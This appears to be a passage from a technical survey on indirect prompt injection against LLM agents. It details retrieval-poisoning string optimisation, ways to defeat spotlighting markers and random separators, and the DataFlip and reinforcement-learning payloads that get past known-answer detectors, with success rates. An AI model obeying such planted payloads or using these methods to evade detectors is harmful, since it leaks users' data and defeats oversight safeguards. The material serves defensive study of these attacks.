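In 2024, correct names hardly helped, and a payload with both names right succeeded 47.7% of the time. A wrong name cut the success rate by about half, so an attacker unsure of a name would have done better to leave it out. In the 2025 test, a wrong name lowered the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and a correct user name raised it by 3.1. Asking a product which model it runs on is unreliable, because many models named the wrong developer in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

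This payload has since become much less effective. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried it on two current models with 20 combinations of banking task and attack, and it never succeeded with no defence in place. With spotlighting, it succeeded in two of the 20 cases against one of the models, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten AgentDojo tasks, with four attempts at each. The payload addressed the model by name and claimed to come from the user, but no model acted on it. Every model did sometimes act on a differently worded instruction in the same place. The comparison of names is therefore mostly of historical interest, and the later results are better evidence about one well-known payload than about indirect injection in general.

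### Predicting the user's request

In many experiments, the attacker knows the user's task. *CommandSans* (2025) tested a defence against human attackers and showed them the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the inbox. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows which data fields the agent will read, and that stronger attackers also know the user's identity and the format of the agent's tools.

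A real attacker can narrow down what the user is likely to ask by choosing what to send. Someone who receives an invoice, for example, will probably ask the assistant to check it or pay it. The attacker can also look for a payload that works with almost any request, as Xie and colleagues did. They drew both practice and test requests at random from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so the 87% success rate in simulation was for requests the attacker had never seen. But the agent read the tool description containing the payload every time, whereas it would read an email or document only if it chose to open it or a search returned it.

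### Getting the payload retrieved

An assistant with access to thousands of documents can't read them all for each request. Typically, an embedding model converts the user's question and every document into embeddings, and the language model receives the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a payload can get through this step, using 11 standard document collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million items. An attempt counted as successful if the payload was among the five documents retrieved, and ordinary payloads never succeeded.

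Their attack adds a short string of tokens, x, to the start of the payload, D. The string gives the model no instructions and serves only to make the document look relevant. The attacker tries to maximise

f(x) = sim( E(q), E(x ∥ D) )

where q is the user's question, E is the embedding model, sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings and ∥ means that one text follows the other. The system retrieves the payload if f(x) is higher than the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document. The attacker can't see the other documents and so doesn't know what score is needed.

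Chang and colleagues search for x using the cross-entropy method, an established technique for problems with too many possible answers to check. It first gives every token the same probability at each position in the string. In each round, it generates 5,000 random strings, scores them with f and selects the best fifth. It then raises the probabilities of the tokens that appear in those strings, so the next round produces more strings like them. Thirty rounds require at most 150,000 queries to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 with one of OpenAI's models.

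The attacker needs to know the question but needs no access to the other documents or the internals of either model. Each string in the main tests targets one question, and the researchers tried 100 questions per collection. Strings of five to ten tokens made retrieval nearly certain in seven of the 11 collections. In harder collections, such as MS MARCO and ArguAna, the retrieval rate typically exceeded 80% with about 15 tokens. The best earlier method for an attacker without access to the embedding model's internals was to copy the question into the payload, which achieved about 20% on ArguAna.

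The attack was more likely to succeed when the genuine documents matched the question less closely, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A payload about an obscure subject therefore has a better chance than one competing with many closely matching documents.

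The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the target uses. Strings designed for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Strings designed for OpenAI's model transferred better, working 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

#### Paraphrasing, perplexity filtering and token masking

Chang and colleagues tested three possible defences at the retrieval step, including paraphrasing, in which the system rewords the user's question before searching. Paraphrasing reduced the retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections, and the attack recovered completely when the researchers designed the string for several wordings at once. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to predict the user's exact words, though it doesn't show that the attack would work if the attacker guessed the wrong subject.

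Perplexity filtering removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of unrelated tokens. The payloads had higher perplexity than genuine documents, but repeating the malicious text lowered their perplexity below that of genuine documents, and they were still retrieved. Xie and colleagues' tool descriptions, which were in fluent English, also passed a perplexity filter. Token masking hides randomly chosen tokens to try to break the string. It had little effect because part of the string was often enough. A defender would also struggle to identify the right tokens to mask, since they can be ordinary words, such as "business", the most common token in the strings for one collection of financial questions.

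All of these tests used systems that search by embeddings alone. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that also match keywords or re-rank results with another model, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

#### Evaluations that assume retrieval

Most evaluations skip this step. They may put the payload in the latest email and have the user ask for the latest email, or use a collection in which the payload is the only document. The resulting success rate is the probability that the model follows the payload once it has read it. For a real attack, that has to be multiplied by the probability of retrieval:

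P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved)

In Chang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary payload in a large collection was never retrieved, so an attack that succeeds 90% of the time in the usual kind of evaluation would have a success rate of zero under those conditions.

The researchers also tested both steps together, using real emails from the former energy company Enron. They used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten questions that a user might ask about the emails, and planted one malicious email for each. In one test, the payload told a group of cooperating GPT-4o agents to run a program that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The payload succeeded 58% of the time when the researchers placed it directly in the context window. When the agents had to retrieve it, it succeeded 72% of the time with the optimised string, and 80% with both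 the string and a copy of the question.

The payload succeeded more often when the agents had to find it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the added text makes the agents more likely to act on the email as well as to retrieve it. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, however, the success rate fell from 54% to 42% with the string and to 36% with the string and the question. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only ten questions and results varied widely between repeated runs.

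How much the retrieval barrier protects a user depends on the application. It matters when an assistant searches years of correspondence to answer a specific question. An assistant that summarises all unread email opens the attacker's message anyway, so an evaluation that assumes retrieval is realistic in that case.

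## Spotlighting: marking and encoding untrusted text

Spotlighting shows a model which parts of its context window came from outside sources. The application changes untrusted text before the model reads it, and the system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the changed text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). It requires no retraining, so developers can use it with another company's model.

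With the mail assistant, the application would mark the body of every message it fetches, including the attacker's. The attacker has to write the email before the application marks it, but if they knew what the marks looked like, they might be able to make part of the email resemble unmarked text from the developer. That would be a reason to keep the marks secret, though later experiments show that attacks can succeed without imitating the developer's text.

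### One sentence in three forms

Hines and colleagues describe three versions of spotlighting, called delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Here is what each does to the sentence "The meeting starts at noon".

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting starts at noon>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^starts^at^noon` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgc3RhcnRzIGF0IG5vb24=` |

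Delimiting puts one symbol before the untrusted text and another after it. In a long document, the nearest symbol may be thousands of words from the payload. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so each word has a reminder beside it that the text is untrusted. Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code, such as base64, which represents any data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. A capable model can decode base64 as it reads, so it can still summarise an email, but none of the encoded text looks like an ordinary instruction.

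### Microsoft's results from 2024

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to forget its earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the model summarised the document and mentioned an odd instruction about a keyword, they counted the attack as a failure.

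The tests used three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. On GPT-3.5, the ASR was initially around 60%. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document hardly changed this, but adding delimiters cut it by about half. In a separate comparison using summaries, datamarking reduced the ASR on GPT-3.5 from about 50% to 3.1%. The table gives the results for datamarking and encoding.

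| Model and task | Datamarking | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5, answering questions | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, answering questions | 1.0% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-003, summaries | 0.0% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-003, answering questions | 0.0% | Not reported |

Encoding did best, but the figures come from GPT-3.5, which made mistakes when decoding. Its performance on ordinary language tasks fell sharply with encoded text, and some attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't read them. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's performance on any of four standard tests.

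The researchers also put a few examples of attacks, with the right responses, in the system prompt. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 5%, close to the result for datamarking, but they didn't trust the figure because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. Datamarking doesn't have that problem, but it was also tested against only one kind of attack, with payloads that weren't adapted to get past it. The keyword test also differs from the attack on the mail assistant, where the attacker would prefer the user to receive a normal summary while the assistant sends the private data elsewhere.

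### What a leaked system prompt gives away

Hines and colleagues say developers must assume that the attacker has the entire system prompt. With spotlighting, that includes the description of the marks.

Delimiting is the easiest version to defeat. An attacker who knows the delimiters can type the closing one partway through the email and follow it with text that seems to come from the developer. For this reason, Hines and colleagues include delimiting only as a comparison and advise against using it.

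With datamarking, the attacker wants the payload to reach the model unmarked, but the application adds its markers after the attacker has finished writing. Typing extra markers would only make the payload look more like outside text. A leak still helps the attacker by revealing where the application puts the markers. If the markers replace spaces, a payload without spaces will reach the model unmarked. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend inserting the marker at random points between tokens, since even text without spaces consists of tokens. They also suggest generating a new marker for each request, so that a leaked one is out of date before anyone can use it.

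A simpler precaution doesn't depend on secrecy. The application can use a character that shouldn't occur in ordinary text and delete any copies of it from incoming messages before adding its own. Hines and colleagues suggest U+E000, one of Unicode's private-use characters. Even an attacker who knew which character the application uses couldn't get a copy of it to the model. The same precaution would work for delimiters, at least against exact copies.

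With encoding, a leak reveals which code the application uses. This defeats the defense if the code is ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. ROT13 has no key, so an attacker who knows the application uses it can write the payload in ROT13, and the application will turn it back into English. If the attacker sends "Gur zrrgvat fgnegf ng abba", the model receives "The meeting starts at noon", while every genuine email in the inbox is scrambled.

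### Is base64 one-way?

Hines and colleagues argue that base64 avoids this problem because it is "a one-way transformation that the attacker cannot control". Base64 isn't one-way in the cryptographic sense, which means easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can decode it instantly, and the defence only works if the model can too.

Base64 is harder to exploit than ROT13 because the attacker needs an email that becomes a readable instruction when the application encodes it, and few emails do.

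The encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits, and each group selects one of 64 characters. Suppose an attacker wants the output to contain the word "Noon". Those four letters decode to the bytes 54, 138 and 39. Byte 54 is the digit 6, and byte 138 can't come directly after a digit in UTF-8, the usual format for text on the internet, so no ordinary email would produce "Noon" at that point in the output.

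An unaccented English character uses only seven of the eight bits in a byte, so three characters can take 2²¹ values, while the four base64 characters that encode them can take 2²⁴. Plain English text can therefore produce only one in eight of the possible four-character groups. For a 40-character output, which has ten groups, the proportion is one in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. The output also can't contain spaces, and its only symbols are the plus sign, the slash and the equals sign.

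Forging a readable instruction would be much harder with base64 than with ROT13, but these limits don't prove it impossible. The attacker can choose from many wordings and any mixture of capitals, and characters from other alphabets would provide more combinations. If the application encodes the raw bytes of an attachment and not just text, the attacker can also use byte 138, and could then produce almost any unbroken run of letters. The claim that base64 is safe against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the transformation is therefore too strong.

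Encoding can also fail when the attacker forges nothing. The model decodes the attacker's text as part of its task, and it may follow instructions in that text even though the encoding marks the text as external.

### The odds of guessing a marker

If the application draws a marker of k characters at random from a set of N, a single guess has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of being right. For five characters from a set of 32, the chance is about 1 in 33.6 million.

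An attacker can guess more than once. If the marker changes each time, the chance of at least one correct guess in m attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/Nᵏ)ᵐ

which is close to m/Nᵏ when m is much smaller than Nᵏ. Participants in the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest sent about 371,000 emails. If each email had contained one guess at a five-character marker, the chance that any of them was right would have been about 1.1%. But an email can contain many guesses. With 1,000 in a single message, the odds improve to about 1 in 34,000. The developer can easily respond by using a longer marker, since ten characters from the same set give about 1.1 quadrillion possibilities.

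An attacker who correctly guesses the delimiter can close the document early. Guessing the marker used in datamarking is less useful, because the attacker still can't remove it from the payload. In both cases, the calculation covers only attacks that require the exact marker.

### Choosing from 84 separators

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed a random form of delimiting that they call Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, the application picks a pair of separators from a list of 84 and puts them around the user's input. The attacker may know the whole list but not which pair the application has picked. For a list of n separators, they estimate the chance of a successful attack as

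P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where p is the average chance that an attack succeeds despite a wrong guess. The formula assumes that a correct guess always succeeds. Wang and colleagues report that p is at most 5% for their list. With 84 separators, P is then at most 1.2% from correct guesses plus 4.9% from wrong ones, or 6.1% in total. An unlimited supply of separators would reduce this only to 5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that don't need the right separator, so keeping it secret does nothing to prevent them.

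The formula also covers only one guess per attempt, but the list of separators is in the project's public code, so an attacker could put all 84 closing separators in one message.

To create the list, Wang and colleagues tested 100 separators against 20 strong attacks, kept the best 20 and had a language model produce variations on them. They repeated the process to find separators that attacks rarely defeated. The best had at least ten characters and contained explicit labels such as "BEGIN". Emoji separators never brought p below 10%, although they would have been no easier for an attacker to guess. Evidently, it matters how clearly a separator marks a boundary for the model, whether or not the attacker knows which separator is used.

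The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. Wang and colleagues tried five ways of explaining the same list of separators to GPT-3.5. The ASR was 21.24% with the best wording, which said that the user's input was between the two separators and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. It was 94.55% with the worst, a terse set of commands about a "valid input zone".

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used the best wording and the best separators against 1,200 attacks of 12 types, with five attempts at each. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 8.17%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 4.28%. GPT-4 was at 1.92% and GPT-3.5 at 1.83%. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33.4% of the time. They don't report how often the same attacks worked with no defence, so these figures don't show how much protection the separators added.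 They also don't explain why GPT-3.5's ASR was so much lower than the 21.24% in the wording test, though the two tests probably used different attacks.

### A fresh separator for every request

An application that picks separators from a fixed list will eventually reuse them. If a reply reveals a separator, an attacker can include it in later messages and wait for the application to pick it again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) address this in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* by generating a new pair of separators for each request. Each separator contains the word BEGIN or END and 24 hexadecimal digits, which the application derives from the time, a session identifier and a random number. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

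In May 2026, they compared this with the list of 84 using an attack that combined disguised spelling with a claim of urgency. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR fell from 88% with the list to 38% with fresh separators, in 100 attempts each. The 95% confidence intervals were 80% to 93% and 29% to 48%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ASR fell from 45% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. On Llama, an attack that splits its instruction into several pieces succeeded 87% of the time with the list and 13% with fresh separators, though with only 30 attempts each.

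The evidence doesn't support attributing the improvement on Llama to secrecy. The payloads were fixed texts that the researchers had prepared in advance, and no separator leaked in any of the runs with disguised spelling. The attacker therefore didn't know the separator in either condition and couldn't have exploited a repeated one.

The separator's form may be a better explanation. The fresh separators are all long and explicitly labelled, while the list contains 84 different designs. Wang and colleagues had already found that the design affects the ASR, and Llama may have detected the new boundaries more reliably. Comparing fresh separators with a fixed one of the same design could settle the question. If the fixed separator did equally well against these attacks, secrecy would have contributed nothing to the result.

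Dorzhiev and Liu found that fresh separators prevented every leak from an attack that imitated boundaries to get the model to repeat the real one. The same attack leaked a separator in 46.7% of attempts with the list. Another attack simply asked the model to repeat the boundary, which worked in every attempt with both methods.

In both studies, the attacker types the user's input and can read the reply. The attacker learns the separator only after the application has finished using it, so using a new separator for each request limits the damage to a single request. An attacker who sends an email might not see the reply at all. The successful requests matter to indirect injection because they show that a payload can refer to a random separator its author has never seen.

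### Tags on the model's answers

*FATH* (2024), short for "Formatting AuThentication with Hash-based tags", tells the model to answer every instruction it receives and to label each answer according to where the instruction came from, whereas most versions of spotlighting tell the model to ignore instructions in outside content. In FATH, the answer to the user's request must carry a secret tag that the application has generated. Ordinary software then passes on only the answer that has this tag.

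This has an advantage over delimiting because the final check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An attacker who doesn't know the tag can't write a ready-made answer that the software will accept. However, the model needs the tag to write its answer, so the tag is in the same context window as the payload. An attacker could use the payload to instruct the model to put the attacker's answer under the user's tag, without naming the tag. The defence then depends on the model not following that instruction.

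The software also can't detect a false answer that has the correct tag. If a planted document causes the model to give the user a false summary, it will still have the right tag. In the email example, the developer would also need to apply the check to tool calls, because the damage occurs when the assistant sends the private data.

### Attacks that leave the delimiters alone

Nasr and colleagues summarize the attack success rate of their adaptive search against spotlighting as above 95%, but the rates for individual models are more varied.

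| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The static ASR of 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection. It already resisted 95% of the static attacks without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack, and the search typically needed 14 queries to find a working payload, compared with 13 without a defence.

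GPT-5 Mini is the exception. The search's success rate against it fell from 75% to 47% with spotlighting, well below the headline figure. The researchers believe a larger search would break this model too, and they warn that results vary considerably between runs. They ran the search only once per scenario, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop spotlighting caused.

Human participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting in the contest. Nasr and colleagues compare success rates with and without the defence on six models, for one pair of user task and attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. On Grok 4, 2.7% succeeded with spotlighting and 10.9% without it. The rate was higher with spotlighting on four of the six models, but this doesn't mean that spotlighting helps attackers, because participants chose which challenges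 to attempt and how often, so the two groups of submissions may differ in skill and effort.

Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting defence they tested only as special delimiter tokens and do not say whether the tokens were random. This sounds like delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. The results are therefore not direct evidence about the other versions, datamarking and encoding.

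Even so, a random delimiter would probably not have helped. The successful payloads that Nasr and colleagues print for spotlighting contain no imitation delimiters. In one, the attacker tells the assistant that it must send a notification email before it can give anyone the information the user asked for. This works because the model treats the extra step as part of the user's task. Nothing in the text is made to look as if it came from the developer. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with spotlighting and those that worked without it, which suggests that attackers didn't need to work around the delimiters.

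### Broken words in the Gemini tests

Shi and colleagues tested a version closer to datamarking. Their application inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. With a bullet in place of the token, the example sentence would read "The meet•ing star•ts at no•on".

Hines and colleagues thought spotlighting worked by making the source of the text more obvious, but said they did not clearly understand why it helped. Shi and colleagues varied the settings and concluded that it works mainly by breaking up tokens. A model normally reads a common word such as "meeting" as one token. When a marker splits the word, the model receives unfamiliar fragments and is less likely to treat the payload as a command, though it can usually still summarise the text.

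In Chinese and Japanese, a single character can carry the meaning of a word, and a marker between characters leaves that meaning intact. Shi and colleagues therefore expect this form of spotlighting to work poorly against payloads in those languages. An attacker could write the payload in one of them even if the user's email was in English, because the model understands both.

Breaking up words could also become less effective as models get better at reading damaged text. In early tests on Gemini 1.5, using payloads designed for the undefended model, spotlighting reduced the ASR to between 0% and 3% on the smaller Flash model. On the more capable Pro model, the ASR was between 3.4% and 33.4%. This difference fits that explanation, but two models are too few to establish a trend. With spotlighting, Flash also gave an empty reply to 67.8% of prompts containing payloads from one attack method,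 up from 7.8% without it, so some of those attacks failed because the assistant produced nothing.

In the adaptive tests on Gemini 2.0, the attacker could practise against the defence. The payload, placed in a calendar invitation, was designed to steal a passport number. Actor Critic uses a model to rewrite the payload, guided by a score based on the target's output probabilities. Beam Search adds a string of tokens to the end of the payload, while TAP rewrites it using only the target's outputs.

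| Attack method | No defence | Spotlighting, payload designed without it | Spotlighting, payload designed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Spotlighting looks effective in the middle column, at least against Actor Critic and Beam Search. Most of that protection disappeared when the attacker designed the payload against the defended model. TAP needed little adaptation, perhaps because its payloads are in natural language and depend less on exact tokens. Finding its best adapted payload took 1,080 queries, compared with 4,320 against the undefended model.

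All three methods kept the ASR below the undefended rate, so spotlighting made the attacks less reliable. But the attacker undid most of its effect without discovering a secret. An attacker who can practise on a system with the same defence can test payloads and measure the responses without knowing which token the application inserts. Changing the token for each request would not prevent this if the token only broke up words, because any token in the same position would have a similar effect.

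### What a secret marker can prevent

A secret marker works well at stopping an attacker from copying the boundary between the developer's text and the email, provided that the application generates it at random, makes it long enough and replaces it for each request. An attacker who obtains an old system prompt then learns nothing about the current marker. Deleting any copies of the marker from incoming text gives much of the same protection, even if the marker isn't secret.

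Neither precaution prevents an attacker from keeping the payload within its boundary and persuading the model to act on it. The model may correctly identify a request as coming from an email and still treat it as relevant to the user's task. The attacker can also refer to the marker without naming it, for example by giving a false explanation of why the text is marked.

Some instructions in marked text are legitimate, so the developer can't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore them all. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that prompts an agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, where an agent that refuses can't finish the task. A marker shows the model where an instruction came from, but the model still has to decide whether the user would want it to comply.

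Hines and colleagues recognised in 2024 that spotlighting was not perfectly secure. They compared it to early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as the caller's voice. Engineers chose tones that people wouldn't produce by accident, but some callers learned to imitate them and made free long-distance calls. The networks eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues thought language models needed a similar separation but saw no straightforward way to build it with the models of the time.

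Microsoft has continued to use spotlighting as one of several defences. In July 2025, its security response team listed it alongside hardened system prompts, a classifier called Prompt Shields and software controls that limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

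## Detectors that rely on a hidden key or prompt

Spotlighting still relies on the model doing the user's task to handle a marked email correctly. A separate detector can stop an attack without relying on that model, either by testing the email first or by checking what the assistant is about to do. Some detectors depend on a secret, such as a random key or a request that the attacker doesn't know about. A language model has to read that secret alongside the attacker's text, and attackers have exploited this without learning the secret.

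### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection looks for planted instructions by testing whether a model follows them. Before the mail assistant reads an email, the application sends the email to a second model, with an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the key, the email passes. If it doesn't, it has presumably obeyed an instruction in the email, and the application blocks the email. *DataSentinel* traces the idea to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima.

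Choudhary and colleagues describe the test in notation that makes its weakness easier to see. A task has an instruction s, data x and a desired output y. The user's task is (s_t, x_t, y_t), which in the email example is the request for a summary, the unread emails and the summary. The attacker's task is (s_e, x_e, y_e), which is the instruction to forward private information, the attacker's address and the forwarded message. The model f does the user's task, and the detection model g runs the test using a detection instruction, s_d(k), that contains the key k. A contaminated input is x_c = z ∥ s_e ∥ x_e, where z is extra wording that makes a model more likely to obey the rest.

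The defender expects two outcomes:

- With a clean email, g(s_d(k) ∥ x_t) = k, because the only instruction is to repeat the key.
- With a contaminated email, g(s_d(k) ∥ x_c) = y_e, because the model follows the attacker's instruction instead.

The detector gives the detection model g an instruction s_d(k), which contains the key k, followed by the text x. It flags x if the model's output, g(s_d(k) ∥ x), does not contain k. In one of *DataSentinel*'s examples, the model read a film review and returned the key, DGDSGNH. When the researchers added an instruction to judge the sentiment of a second review, the model returned "negative" instead of the key.

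Seven random capital letters give about 8 billion possible keys, so the attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one and including it in the payload. But the test looks for instructions of any kind, and DataSentinel acknowledges that this may flag harmless ones. A colleague's email asking for a reply by Friday could be an example.

### Training a more suggestible detector

An ordinary model is an unreliable detector because it sometimes fails to repeat the key after reading harmless text, and sometimes repeats it even when the text contains a payload. DataSentinel trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection, so that it will fail to repeat the key whenever the text contains a competing instruction.

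The training simulates a contest. The attacker's side looks for the contaminated text x_c that maximises

−ℓ( k, g(s_d(k) ∥ x_c) ) − α ℓ( y_e, f(s_t ∥ x_c) )

where the loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired output, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards a payload for making the detection model return the key, and the second rewards it for making the assistant's model do the attacker's task. The defender's side then adjusts g to minimise

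−avg ℓ( k, g(s_d(k) ∥ x_c) ) + β avg ℓ( k, g(s_d(k) ∥ x_t) )

The first average trains the model not to output the key on contaminated texts, and the second trains it to output the key on clean ones. β sets the balance between them. This is called minimax training because one side minimises what the other maximises.

The researchers ran three rounds, each with 10 steps to optimise the wording z and 500 steps to update the detection model, using examples of a summarisation task. This took about three hours on one graphics processor, which they estimate would cost $0.90 to rent.

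The simulated attacker knows the key, but the real attacker in DataSentinel's threat model does not. The real attacker knows everything else, including the user's instruction and data, the parameters of both models and the wording of the detection instruction. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, since the defender relies only on the secrecy of a random string that is easy to replace.

In its own tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of payloads from nine existing attacks and flagged no more than 1% of clean texts. The researchers also designed three adaptive attacks. In one, the payload told the model to repeat a text if asked to do so and otherwise to follow the attacker's instruction, and the trained detector caught every example.

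Another adaptive attack optimised the payload using randomly chosen substitute keys. The detector missed at most 6% of these payloads for six of the seven user tasks, but 87% when the user and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis. The researchers explain that the attacker then doesn't need an instruction, only data that makes the model give the wrong answer. By the same reasoning, a false claim in an email could corrupt the assistant's summary without giving the detector any instruction to follow.

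### Using a key without knowing it

The detection model has to read the key to repeat it, so the application must put the key in the same context window as the payload. An attacker can therefore refer to the key in the payload as the string the model has just been asked to repeat.

The attacker also needs the same email to have a different effect when the assistant reads it. The email appears with the detection instruction during the test and with the user's request afterwards. A model can tell these apart, so the attacker can write a payload with an instruction to return the key if the detection instruction is present and do the attacker's task otherwise. Such a payload achieves both g(s_d(k) ∥ x_c) = k and f(s_t ∥ x_c) = y_e.

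Choudhary and colleagues write the probability that the detector misses a payload as

ε₁ + ε₂ · I

where ε₁ is the probability that the detection model follows the detection instruction despite the payload, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the payload. I equals 1 if following the payload produces the key and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary payload, I is 0 and only ε₁ matters. For a conditional payload, I is 1, and the model returns the key whichever instruction it follows. The detector catches the attack only if the model fails to follow either.

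Suppose an untrained model follows the test 30% of the time and the payload 60% of the time. Used as a detector, it misses 30% of ordinary payloads and 90% of conditional ones. If training changes the probability of following the test to 1% and the payload to 98%, the detector misses 1% of ordinary payloads and 99% of conditional ones. Training that improves detection of existing attacks therefore also makes the detector more likely to follow an attack written for it.

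### DataFlip

Choudhary and colleagues turned this argument into an attack called DataFlip. They wrote the payload by hand, without using an optimisation method or either model's parameters. They assumed the attacker can query both models and knows the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key.

They first tested whether the payload could make DataSentinel's detection model output an unknown key, using 500 random keys. A model that ignored the payload would also output the key, so they added an instruction to the payload to output a specific word after it. The key and the word both appeared 94.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the model was following the payload.

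They then tested complete attacks on seven language tasks, using 600 contaminated inputs for each task the attacker wanted done. The table shows how often the detector caught them and how well Claude 4 Sonnet, one of four models they attacked, performed the attacker's task. In the last column, inputs that the detector caught score zero.

| Attacker's task | Detected | Attack score, no detector | Attack score, with detector |
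|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Finding duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| Summarisation | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline figures are a detection rate as low as 1.5% (1.3% in its detailed results) and a success rate of up to 88%. The success rate comes from sentiment analysis, which Claude performed with 96% accuracy when asked directly, so the attacker lost little accuracy by going through the detector. These success scores measure the quality of the answers, not simply the share of attacks that worked. Summaries score lower partly because they are graded on how closely their wording matches a reference summary, and Claude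 scored only 42.6% on that task even without an attack.

Summarisation was also DataSentinel's training task, and the detection model may have learned to follow summary requests so readily that it sometimes carried out the wrong branch of the payload. Even so, the detector missed nearly half of these attacks.

DataFlip uses the same basic idea as the conditional payload that DataSentinel had caught every time, but it refers to the detection instruction more explicitly and leaves out all the harmless text that surrounded the earlier payload. It is unclear from the results which change mattered, but they show that one failed handwritten attempt is weak evidence against an idea.

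Someone who sends an email to the mail assistant controls the whole email, as DataFlip requires, and could practise on the trained detection model because its developers have released it. But the attacks in these tests only had to change a model's written answer, while stealing data would also require the assistant to call the right tool.

### Did the training make the detector worse?

Choudhary and colleagues also ran the test with the original Mistral 7B, the model that was trained further to make DataSentinel's detector. The detector missed between 46.5% and 98.7% of DataFlip's payloads, depending on the attacker's task, while the original model missed between 4.5% and 11.7%. The researchers conclude that the further training made detection worse.

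The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the untrained model also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean texts. It usually failed to repeat the key whether or not there was an attack, so it would catch most payloads but be unusable as a detector.

*DataSentinel* reported much lower false alarm rates for untrained known-answer detection, between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the setup differed. In those tests, training helped against conditional payloads. One handwritten version, which also asked the model to complete its original task, got past the untrained detector up to 35% of the time but never the trained one.

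The formula is a better reason than the experiment to expect training to backfire. DataFlip works when the detection model follows the payload's instructions, and DataSentinel trains the model to do that. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare the trained detector with an untrained one that reliably repeats the key on clean text.

### Redefining the task

Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel in a different way. In one experiment, the user wanted a model to judge the sentiment of a text, while the attacker wanted it to classify the text as spam or normal. The payload they print describes spam classification as the main task and sentiment as a clue to the right label, without mentioning a key or a test. The attacker's task therefore seems to include the user's.

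The attacker achieved more than 80% accuracy on both tasks tested, sentiment analysis and spam detection, about the same as without a defence. Every payload got past the detector. Nasr and colleagues point out that this kind of attack is hard to detect because it redefines terms without changing the form of the answer.

The payloads came from the paper's reinforcement-learning attack. The score that guided the attack included how likely the detection model was to return the secret key, weighted 1.5 times as heavily as success on the attacker's task. Early attempts scored poorly, but partway through training the attacking model found a few that partly worked, and its scores then rose sharply.

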